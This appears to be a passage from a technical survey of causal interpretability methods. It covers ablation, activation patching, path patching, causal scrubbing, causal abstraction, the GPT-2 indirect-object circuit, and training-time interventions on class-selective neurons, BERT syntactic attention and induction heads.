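In the published version of the survey, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) define the effect of an intervention as a difference between two runs on the same input. Let $m$ be a measure of performance, $x$ the input and $Z$ the activation of a component. The indirect effect of the component is

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x) - m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z')\big),$$

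where "do" means that the experimenter sets $Z$ to the value $z'$ and lets the rest of the network run as usual. A large positive effect means that performance fell. The variants of ablation differ in the choice of $z'$:

- *Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero.
- *Mean ablation* sets it to its average over a set of reference inputs.
- *Resample ablation* sets it to the value it takes on another input, chosen at random.

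Zero, mean and resample ablation can give very different results. Suppose a head outputs 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half, and a later layer subtracts 10 and acts on the sign. The result of the subtraction is normally −1 or 1, but zero ablation makes it −10. Mean ablation makes it 0, which removes the information about the input but is also a value that never occurs normally. Resample ablation makes it −1 or 1, which are both normal values, but which of them it is no longer depends on the current input.

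When researchers say that a component doesn't matter, they usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, and rarely that the network would work with it deleted. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* therefore recommends resampling, which removes that information while keeping the usual range of values. Resampling makes unnatural activations less likely but does not rule them out, because familiar values can still form unfamiliar combinations.

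The information that mean ablation removes depends on the inputs used to compute the mean. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied what GPT-2 small predicts after prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They had found zero ablation noisy, so they replaced activations with averages. Every sentence in this task repeats one name, and an average over such sentences would still retain that information, so they averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three different names.

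### Activation patching step by step

Ablation removes everything a component contributes on an input. Activation patching can be more selective, because the experimenter chooses two prompts that differ in one respect and transfers only that difference. *PatchLens* (2026) summarises the method as two prompts and three forward passes (a forward pass is one run of the network from input to output). The procedure for the sentence about Mary and John is as follows.

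1. *Clean run.* Run the original sentence and save the activations. The model should favour "Mary".
2. *Corrupted run.* Run a version that ends "Mary gave a drink to". The model should now favour "John".
3. *Patched run.* Run the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one head at one position, with its value from the clean run. Let all later layers recompute.

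The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The fraction of the gap that the patch recovers is

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose the three runs give these logits:

| Run | "Mary" | "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
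| Corrupted | 12.0 | 14.0 | −2.0 |
| Patched | 13.5 | 12.5 | 1.0 |

Then $R = (1 - (-2))/(3 - (-2)) = 3/5 = 0.6$, so the patch recovers 60% of the gap. A score of 0 would mean the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 would mean it fully restored the clean preference.

A patch can raise $R$ just by damaging the model. If the damage left the model with no preference between the names, the logit difference would be 0 and $R$ would still be 0.4. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) therefore advises checking the logit of each answer separately. In the example, the logit of "Mary" rose by 1.5 and the logit of "John" fell by 1.5, so the patch did more than weaken the wrong answer.

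Heimersheim and Nanda still trust the logit difference more than other measures. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logit difference is roughly linear in that stream, so equal contributions change it by about the same amount. In contrast, a component that adds 2 to the answer's logit can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is worse for exploration, because a useful component doesn't change accuracy unless it pushes the answer over the threshold.

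A patch can reveal only components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the original sentence shows where it handles the language. Neither pair will reveal a component that detects that the answer should be a place, because that is true of every prompt. This makes patching precise but limits each result to the kind of prompts tested.

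### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The procedure above, called denoising, inserts clean activations into a corrupted run. It tests whether a component is *sufficient* to restore a behaviour when the rest of the input is corrupted. The reverse procedure, noising, inserts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the component is *necessary* to maintain the behaviour when the rest is clean. Noising is a resample ablation in which the other input is carefully chosen.

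Heimersheim and Nanda use two tiny circuits to show that these tests can disagree. Components A and B feed into C, which produces the output. A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted prompt.

| Circuit | Denoising A: insert its clean value into the corrupted run | Noising A: insert its corrupted value into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 1 AND 0 = 0, so nothing recovers | 0 AND 1 = 0, so the behaviour breaks |
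| C = A OR B | 1 OR 0 = 1, so the behaviour recovers | 0 OR 1 = 1, so nothing changes |

B gives the same results as A. Someone who used only denoising on the AND circuit, or only noising on the OR circuit, would find C but miss both of its inputs. Real networks contain both arrangements. A head that depends on the output of an earlier head resembles an AND gate, and a backup head that takes over when another fails resembles an OR gate.

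Even the terms cause confusion. The recovery formula above measures restoration, but Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, a page of documentation for interpretability tools, gives the same formula and describes the result as "necessity-oriented". In the OR circuit, A would score 1 even though the network works without it.

Showing that a component is sufficient can also miss other components the model needs. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron alone recovers "Prize". The neuron's clean activation already contains the result of the head's work, so the head looks irrelevant. Noising identifies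 the head, the neuron and both input words.

### Path patching

When researchers patch a head, the change spreads to everything downstream. Suppose that patching component A changes the output and that a later component, B, reads from A. A may affect the output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B amplifies or dampens its signal. Ordinary patching of each component does not distinguish between these two cases.

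Path patching separates a component's direct effects from its indirect ones by restricting the paths through which a change can spread. Wang and colleagues introduced the version that most later work on circuits follows. They used four forward passes to measure how a sending head directly affects one receiving component.

1. Run the original prompt and save all activations.
2. Run a prompt with different names and save its activations too.
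3. Run the original prompt with the sender's output taken from the second prompt and every other head frozen at its original value. Record what the receiver would compute. The change can reach the receiver through the residual stream and the MLPs, but not through another head.
4. Run the original prompt once more with only the receiver set to the recorded value. Let everything after it recompute, and compare the logit difference with that of the original run.

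The receiver can be as specific as the query of one attention head, so path patching can test whether one head changes where another attends. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the idea into a general way to express claims about which parts of a network are responsible for a behaviour.

The method is expensive, because the number of paths grows much faster than the number of components. Researchers often make a first selection with attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from gradients. If $a$ is an activation in the current run, $a'$ its replacement and $m$ the measure,

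$$\Delta m \approx (a' - a)\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

One backward pass (the calculation used in training to find gradients) gives the derivative of the output with respect to every activation. Estimating a patch's effect from these derivatives assumes that the output changes in proportion to the change in activation, so researchers check the important paths with real patches afterwards.

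### Causal scrubbing

Path patching can show that a signal matters and which route it takes, but not what it represents. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about what the signal represents by making every activation swap that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true.

Redwood Research illustrates causal scrubbing with a network that receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A computes whether the first number exceeds 3, component B computes whether the second does, and a later component computes whether either is true. The third number and component C are irrelevant. The first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so replacing A's activation on one input with its activation on the other shouldn't change the output. Nor should replacing C's activation with its value on any other input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many of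 these random replacements as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run. If performance doesn't drop, the components seem to carry the stated information, and performance doesn't seem to depend on anything else in them.

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, measured the surviving performance as

$$L_{CS} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}},$$

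where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss of a model that gives every token the same logit. With a random loss of 4.0, a normal loss of 0.5 and a scrubbed loss of 0.85, the score would be 0.9.

Their own case shows how correlational and causal evidence can work together. They trained a six-layer transformer with one head per layer to find the path from the root of a tree to a goal, and it solved 99.7% of new trees. They suspected that the model starts at the goal and climbs one level per layer. The first support came from a probe. After the first layer, the probe could recover each connection of the tree almost perfectly at the position of the connection's lower node (an F1 score of 1.00, up from 0.11 before that layer).

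The probe could not show that the model used this information to climb the tree. So Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of the head in layer $\ell$ with its output on a different tree that had the same node $\ell-1$ levels above the goal. If the head's role is to fetch that node, the swap should not hurt performance. The model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five steps. On longer paths, swapping the heads in the last two layers caused the model to make confident mistakes, so the description of those two heads holds for only part of the task.

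A poor hypothesis can still pass causal scrubbing. A hypothesis that every detail of every component matters permits no swaps, so it passes trivially. Adding a useless component to the list of important ones does not lower the score either. Redwood Research acknowledges that the test cannot eliminate all incorrect hypotheses.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing mostly checks that performance stays the same after swaps that shouldn't matter under the hypothesis. In an interchange intervention, researchers make a swap that should change the output and use the hypothesized algorithm to predict the new output.

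Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes $S = a + b$ and then $S + c$. Researchers run it on a base input (1, 2, 3) and a source input (4, 5, 6), then copy the activation that supposedly holds $S$ from the source run into the base run. If the hypothesis is right, $S$ is now 9 and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. Without the copied activation, it answers 6 on the base input and 15 on the source input. General damage would be very unlikely to produce 12 consistently.

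The underlying theory is called causal abstraction. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if researchers can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network so that corresponding interventions on both have the same result. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses a graded version, interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of matched interventions after which the algorithm and the network give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that, for large language models, researchers can in practice aim only for approximate abstraction, with an accuracy below 100%.

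Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) that ablation, activation patching, path patching and causal scrubbing all fit within this theory. An ordinary patch, for instance, corresponds to a simple algorithm with one variable between the input and the output. A large patching effect therefore supports only a modest claim, because many detailed algorithms contain such a variable. Geiger and colleagues also extend the theory to variables that a network spreads across many neurons. To test these, researchers swap a subspace of the activations, and they have to check that the network normally uses that subspace.

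Of the methods covered so far, interchange interventions come closest to testing for a mechanistic role, the top rung of Huang's ladder. However, researchers must already have an algorithm in mind, and a high accuracy applies only to the inputs tested and to the chosen matching between the algorithm's variables and parts of the network.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known use of these methods is Wang and colleagues' study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences about Mary and John. Across 100,000 sentences, the model assigned the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple algorithm could predict the indirect object by finding the names, discarding any that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit, or subset of the network's components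 and connections, that carries out this task.

They started at the output and worked backwards. Path patching from each head to the logits revealed three heads that strongly favoured the right name. Path patching to the *queries* of those heads revealed four more that controlled what they attended to, and they continued this way towards the input. At each stage they also studied the heads' attention and separately tested what the heads did. For example, they fed the three heads nearest the output a single name at a time and simulated perfect attention to it. In over 95% of cases the name was among the five tokens that the head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

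The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record, just after the first "John", that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first and send a similar signal |
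| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Pass the signal on, so that the name movers avoid "John" |
| Name-mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover heads | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The heads matter only at certain positions in the sentence, and the circuit contains just 1.1% of all combinations of head and position.

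Wang and colleagues also used patching to find out *what* the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) tell the name movers. The message could be the name to avoid or its position in the sentence. They built sentences in which one kind of information was reversed or random and patched the heads' output from those sentences into normal runs. If $P$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name signal, then the logit difference was roughly

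$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T.$$

Position matters more than twice as much as the name. Reversing the position signal alone changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John".

Two of the circuit's induction heads had among the five highest prefix-matching scores in the model on repeated random text, where they also promoted the token that came next. In this task, the circuit uses their output mainly to locate the first "John". The prefix-matching score correctly identified where the heads attend, but their role in this task was unexpected.

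### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the whole model $M$, and $F(C)$ the logit difference after mean-ablating every head outside the circuit $C$.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform like the whole model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. The difference was 0.46, which is 13% of the whole model's score of 3.56, so the circuit is usually said to recover 87% of the model's performance.

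**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to further damage. If $K$ is any set of heads in the circuit, then

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means "with $K$ removed". The reason for this test is the OR gate. If a model has two parallel circuits that each do the whole job, either one is faithful by itself. But when researchers remove it, the model carries on and the supposed circuit does not. Nobody can try every possible $K$, so Wang and colleagues sampled. The difference was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. When they searched deliberately for bad cases, they found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit failed this hardest test, and they could not explain most of the sets responsible.

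**Minimality** requires every component to do something. For each component $v$ there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The extra removal of $K$ is necessary because a backup head, for instance, shows its effect only once the heads it replaces are gone. Every component passed, but some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

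Judging by faithfulness alone can favor a less complete circuit. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit for comparison, leaving out the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was only 0.1 from the model's, closer than the full circuit's, but it did much worse on completeness when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. Leaving out negative heads can even improve the faithfulness score, because those heads lower performance.

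The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. A control sentence about John lowered the rate to 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. Their account covers only the attention heads, although the model could not do the task without its MLPs after the first layer. They left the role of those MLPs to future work.

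### Circuit evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Faithfulness is now the standard test. Mueller and colleagues would like researchers to report four properties: faithfulness, sparsity (how little of the network the explanation uses), generality (how wide a range of inputs it covers) and selectivity (whether it explains only the behaviour of interest). Reporting sparsity is becoming common. Tests of generality are rare because researchers must first build suitable out-of-distribution examples. Researchers seldom measure selectivity and tend to assume that a small, faithful circuit must be selective. Tigges and colleagues say that completeness, as Wang and colleagues define it, is also seldom tested because doing so is complicated and resource-intensive.

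Researchers still rely heavily on the indirect-object circuit as a reference when they test automatic methods of finding circuits. But an AI agent that names the right heads may be reciting the circuit from memory, so its answer is weak evidence that it can discover circuits by itself. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups of heads and cites the published work, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic.

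A more basic worry about patching one component at a time is that a component's effect may depend on the state of the others. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether a head's measured effect still holds after an earlier head changes. In the OR circuit, corrupting B has no effect while A is clean, but it breaks the behaviour once A is corrupted too.

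Kadu and colleagues calculated how much patching single components can miss in an idealised case. Suppose the output is a cubic polynomial in the activations of two components, and the second activation is a linear function of the first unless someone patches it. The polynomial has 10 coefficients, but all possible single patches together determine only 7 combinations of them, leaving 30% undetermined. With five components, the polynomial has 56 coefficients and single patches determine 16 combinations, leaving 71.4% undetermined. The gap was less extreme in real networks. In 185 runs on three language models, single patches always revealed differences of this kind to some extent. But in 171 of the runs, the interaction they had predicted was more than ten times as visible (in mean square) when they patched both components together.

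They then tested one link in the indirect-object circuit directly. Let $y(A,B)$ be the logit difference when the output of an S-inhibition head is $A$ and the output of a name mover is $B$, with 0 for a clean output and 1 for a replaced one. The change in the name mover's effect is

$$\big[y(1,1) - y(1,0)\big] - \big[y(0,1) - y(0,0)\big].$$

Ordinary single patches give the second bracket but not the first. In the OR circuit this quantity is −1, and for components whose effects add up it is 0. In the median run it was 2.62% of the effect's typical size, and a preregistered repetition on 24 new prompts also met the criteria for a small change. So a given output of the name mover has nearly the same effect whatever the earlier head does. The earlier head may still be important, because it mainly influences what the name mover outputs, which the test holds fixed. Kadu and colleagues call the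 result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive. The effects of other pairs of heads might be just as close to additive.

### Patching at successive checkpoints

Every experiment so far in this section tests a network at one point in training. Researchers can also repeat the same patch at many checkpoints to measure how its causal effect changes over training.

Boshi Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, using eight-layer transformers that learned invented facts about 2,000 entities. The models had to combine two facts, as one would combine "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" to work out when Barack's wife was born. Michelle is the bridge between the facts. In one run, the model fitted its training examples after about 14,000 steps but still got over 90% of new combinations wrong. It took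 about 50 times as many steps to get almost all of them right.

To see what changed in between, they took 300 training examples and ran three passes on each at every checkpoint. The first, the normal run, used the original question. The second, the perturbed run, replaced one token, such as "wife", so that the answer changed. The third repeated the normal run with one activation taken from the perturbed run. The causal strength of that activation is the share of examples in which this replacement changed the model's answer. This is noising, since it puts a corrupted activation into a clean run.

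The most revealing activation was in layer 5, at the position of the first relation ("wife"). The logit lens, a diagnostic that converts an intermediate activation into logits as if it came from the last layer, showed the bridge entity prominently there throughout grokking. But the activation's causal strength was very weak at the start and grew considerably as the model learned to generalise. The model apparently identified the wife long before it used that result to answer the question. At first it had mostly memorised the answer to each complete question.

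This is a real example of the problem that motivates intervention. A researcher who had only the logit lens reading at this position would have placed the two-step reasoning much too early. They could not have caught the mistake from the model's answers on these examples, because those were right the whole time. The logit lens was still somewhat useful at the position of the second relation, where it showed that relation becoming more prominent in layer 5 during grokking.

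Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through a much longer and more realistic training process, using the Pythia family of open language models. Each model has 154 public checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of training. For models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the researchers used a refined form of attribution patching at every checkpoint to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on each of four tasks, including the one about Mary and John. They then used path patching to examine the Mary and John circuit more closely in the models that had learned that task.

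The heads that made up the circuit changed during training. In the model with 160 million parameters, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance stayed steady. To find out whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues took each step of the circuit and divided the effect of ablating the heads responsible for it by the effect of ablating everything that could have influenced it. This ratio was mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. It stayed fairly stable for each step after the circuit had formed, even while the heads changed.

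A claim about a particular head may therefore hold at one checkpoint and fail at another, while a claim about the algorithm's steps holds at both. Two careful researchers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one ablated head 6 at 10 billion tokens and the other at 100 billion. The evidence that the algorithm stays stable is modest so far, since Tigges and colleagues tested this in detail on only one simple task and one family of models.

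They also conclude that name movers and similar heads are probably responsible for the *emergence* of the ability. Path patching supports the claim that the models depend on these heads once the circuit exists, but the only evidence that the heads caused the ability to emerge is that they appeared during or just before the improvement in performance. Testing this would require intervening during training.

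## The case for intervening during training

Ablation and patching show what a network depends on at one moment in training, even when researchers repeat them at many checkpoints. But a network can come to depend on something it never needed to learn. A structure may form early as a by-product, and later layers may then adjust to it. Removing it from the trained network hurts performance, although a network that had never formed it might have learned the task equally well. Conversely, a structure may be essential early in training and useless afterwards, so ablating it at the end would wrongly suggest that it never mattered. Some researchers therefore think that claims about how an ability develops require experiments that intervene during training.

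Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that ablation cannot show whether having a property helps a network or whether the network needs to learn it. Ablation shows only what happens when researchers remove a neuron from a network that had it throughout training. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, borrow the terms "spandrel" and "vestigial trait" from evolutionary biology. A spandrel is a trait that arises as a side effect of something else, as the human chin may be. A vestigial trait, such as the tailbone, has lost its original use. If other parts of a network have grown around a vestigial structure, the network may not recover from losing it, and an ablation will make the structure look essential.

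### What each intervention changes

Researchers can test a developmental claim in several ways, which differ in what they leave alone and in their likely side effects.

| Intervention | What researchers change | What they hold fixed | What else it may disturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| A term in the loss | They reward or penalise a diagnostic | Data and architecture | Anything that rises and falls with the diagnostic; the network may also keep the structure in a form that the diagnostic misses |
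| Reweighted data | They make some tokens or examples count for more | Architecture and the form of the loss | Everything else that those examples teach |
| A changed architecture | They make a computation easier, harder or impossible | Data and loss | The network's capacity, and other mechanisms that use the same part |
| Clamped activations | They set chosen internal values at every training step | Data, loss and the freedom of the other parts to learn | Other uses of the clamped part; the clamp may also supply part of the answer |
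| Activations copied between checkpoints | They put a later checkpoint's activations into an earlier one | All the weights of the earlier checkpoint | The copied values bring along the work of other parts of the later network |

Copying between checkpoints involves no new training, so it can show what an earlier network lacked, but not how training would have gone if the network had gained it sooner. Reweighting data changes the reason for a structure to form, but it usually changes the reason to learn the ability as well. Clamps and added loss terms act more directly on the structure.

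### Class-selective neurons

Many networks that classify images contain neurons that respond mainly to one class of image, and researchers had often used such neurons to explain what a network does. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested their importance by ablation. They measured each neuron's class selectivity as

$$S = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

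where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all the others. A neuron that averages 3 on its favourite class and 1 elsewhere has a selectivity of 0.5. A neuron that responds to only one class scores 1.

They then set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how much the loss rose. If selective neurons mattered most to performance, removing them should have raised the loss most. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the increase in loss was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to raise the loss less.

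*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) partly defended the importance of single neurons. It found that some neurons matter for accuracy on particular classes, an effect that average accuracy across all classes can hide. But in overall accuracy, single neurons had only a small advantage over random directions in activation space.

Both studies ablated finished networks. Leavitt and Morcos instead changed how much selectivity the networks learned, by adding a term to the loss:

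$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\bar{S},$$

where $\bar S$ is the average selectivity of the neurons, taken within each layer and then across layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They trained 20 networks with different seeds at each setting.

One of the networks was ResNet18, a standard image classifier, trained on a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection. Without the extra term, it had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With $\alpha=-1$, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With $\alpha=-3$, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value tested, and at $\alpha=5$ accuracy was only about 25%. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity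 by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only two percentage points.

A network might satisfy the penalty by spreading the same selectivity over combinations of neurons, which the index would not detect. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. Selectivity in these combinations also fell as the penalty grew, so it had not simply moved there from single neurons. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) took the results to mean that selectivity in single neurons may be a red herring.

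Three years later, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), a group that included Leavitt and Morcos, complicated this conclusion in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They trained a larger classifier, ResNet-50, on the full ImageNet task. Selectivity in its early and middle layers jumped during the first epoch and fell quickly over the next three to five epochs. Penalising selectivity in those layers from the start made the final network significantly less accurate, but starting the penalty at epoch 5 made little difference. The two treatments differed only in the first five epochs, so the harm must have started then.

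Ablation showed this only faintly. Removing selective neurons from the early and middle layers did more damage at early checkpoints than at late ones, but at every epoch it did less than removing random neurons. Someone relying on ablation would therefore have judged selective neurons relatively unimportant even in the period when suppressing them did lasting harm. Ranadive and colleagues describe the selective neurons in the early and middle layers of finished networks as vestigial.

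It is unclear why suppressing selectivity from the start of training helped ResNet-18 and harmed ResNet-50. The experiments also used different data and penalized different sets of layers. Ranadive and colleagues suspect that early selectivity provides a crude shortcut, since the network is almost linear at that stage and later layers can reuse class information from earlier ones, but they say that the mechanism is unknown. Early training is also fragile in general, and they cite work in which corrupted labels during this period permanently lowered a network's performance. Applying an equally strong early penalty to an unrelated property would help show whether the loss of selectivity itself caused the harm.

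### Syntactic attention in BERT

Chen and colleagues applied the same approach to BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, so each position can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. Researchers had found that some of BERT's attention heads follow grammatical links, such as from an adjective to the noun it describes. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. Their diagnostic takes the best head for each type of grammatical link and counts how often that head attends most strongly to the linked word.

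They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has an acceptable sentence ("These patients do respect themselves") and an unacceptable one ("These patients do respect himself"). The model is right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5.

Across 25 finished public BERT models trained with different seeds, the diagnostic had no significant correlation with loss or BLiMP score. (Chen and colleagues report $R^2$ values of −2,821 and −317, which an ordinary least-squares line with an intercept cannot produce on the data it was fitted to, so their scatter plots are better evidence than these numbers.) The structure could still be necessary despite the missing correlation, because all 25 models may have had as much of it as they needed. Any differences beyond that amount would not affect their grammar.

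The course of training was more suggestive. In three runs of their own, Chen and colleagues located the onset of each change at the sharpest upward bend in its curve:

$$\mathrm{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t\,\big\{[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)] - [f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]\big\}.$$

If a score is 0.20, 0.22 and 0.50 at three evenly spaced checkpoints, the bend at the middle one is the second increase minus the first, or 0.28 − 0.02 = 0.26. In every run, the diagnostic jumped first and the BLiMP score jumped shortly afterwards, during a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. This order is only weak evidence that the structure enabled the ability.

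To change the structure itself, they added a term to BERT's usual loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i}\;\sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i,x_j), \qquad \gamma(x_i,x_j) = \max_{h,l}\alpha^{(h,l)}_{ij} + \max_{h,l}\alpha^{(h,l)}_{ji}.$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the loss on the missing words, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $x_i$, and $\alpha^{(h,l)}_{ij}$ is the attention from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. The term $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight from one word to the other in any head, plus the largest in the opposite direction. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it.

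The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 and 300,000 steps. The researchers trained each model further on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, before testing it.

| Syntactic attention | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77, then 1.55 | 0.74, then 0.74 | 0.74, then 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39, then 2.17 | 0.59, then 0.63 | 0.74, then 0.77 |
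| Suppressed throughout | 2.02, then 1.76 | 0.69, then 0.73 | 0.67, then 0.62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75, then 1.55 | 0.74, then 0.75 | 0.75, then 0.76 |

When syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training, neither jump appeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that grammatical ability requires syntactic attention. That is a little too strong, because models trained this way still scored 0.62 at the end, about half as far above guessing as normal models. Chen and colleagues accept that the models eventually find other ways to represent some of the grammar.

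Promoting syntactic attention throughout training lowered the loss early on but made the models much worse later, and did not clearly improve their grammar. Chen and colleagues infer that syntactic attention competes with other useful things a model could learn. Models trained with syntactic attention suppressed support this inference. Their loss bent sharply at about 6,000 steps, well before the usual bend, and they seemed to be learning to use words from further away and to rely less on distance.

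If the two strategies compete, briefly delaying syntactic attention might let a model benefit from both. Suppressing it for the first 3,000 steps made its usual jump earlier and larger, and slightly lowered the loss at 100,000 steps. But Chen and colleagues chose 3,000 steps because that setting had the lowest loss at 100,000 steps, which favours it in the comparison, and the advantage had gone by 300,000 steps. Changing when the suppression ended had larger effects, which no ablation of a finished model could have revealed. Models did worst on every measure when the researchers ended it during the early bend at about 6,000 steps. After much longer suppression, the jump in syntactic attention never came.

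### Whether the penalty damaged something else

The promoted models had worse loss and GLUE scores than the suppressed models, but their grammar was normal. So the penalty on attention can do a lot of general damage to a BERT without harming its grammar, which suggests that the suppressed models' poor grammar was not just a consequence of general damage. The harm in the suppressed models also became more specific to grammar over time. By 300,000 steps, their GLUE score had almost caught up with normal training while their BLiMP score was still far behind, although their loss was worse too.

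Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may affect some factor entangled with syntactic attention. They reply that they chose a narrow target, and that the jump in grammatical ability consistently followed the jump in syntactic attention, even when they changed when the attention jump happened. They therefore claim a causal role for syntactic attention or for something strongly associated with it.

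One such associated factor is attention to nearby words. Grammatically linked words are often close together, so a penalty on attention between them is partly a penalty on attention to nearby words. The suppressed models did pay less attention to nearby words than normal ones. The models may therefore have needed local attention in general, and its grammatical pattern may have been incidental. Chen and colleagues could have tested this by penalising attention between unrelated words that were equally close together, but they report no such run. If grammar developed normally under that penalty, their explanation would be much more convincing.

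### Clamping activations

A term in the loss pushes training towards or away from a structure, but researchers cannot control exactly how the network responds. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) instead sets chosen activations to fixed or computed values at every training step and lets the rest of the network learn with those values in place. The paper calls this clamping and takes the idea from optogenetics, a technique in which neuroscientists use light to control the activity of particular neurons.

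The networks were two-layer transformers without MLPs. Each input sequence showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the network had to give its label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network had to read them from the context. At first it learned only to choose one of the two labels shown, which is right half the time. After a long plateau, induction heads formed and the loss fell suddenly.

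Clamping can show whether a network needed all its parts to learn. In a network trained by Singh and colleagues, all eight second-layer heads became induction heads to some extent, but ablating any one of them after training lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. They then used clamping to train new networks in which only one second-layer head was ever active. Each learned the training task almost perfectly, though more slowly. The extra heads therefore sped up learning but were not necessary for it.

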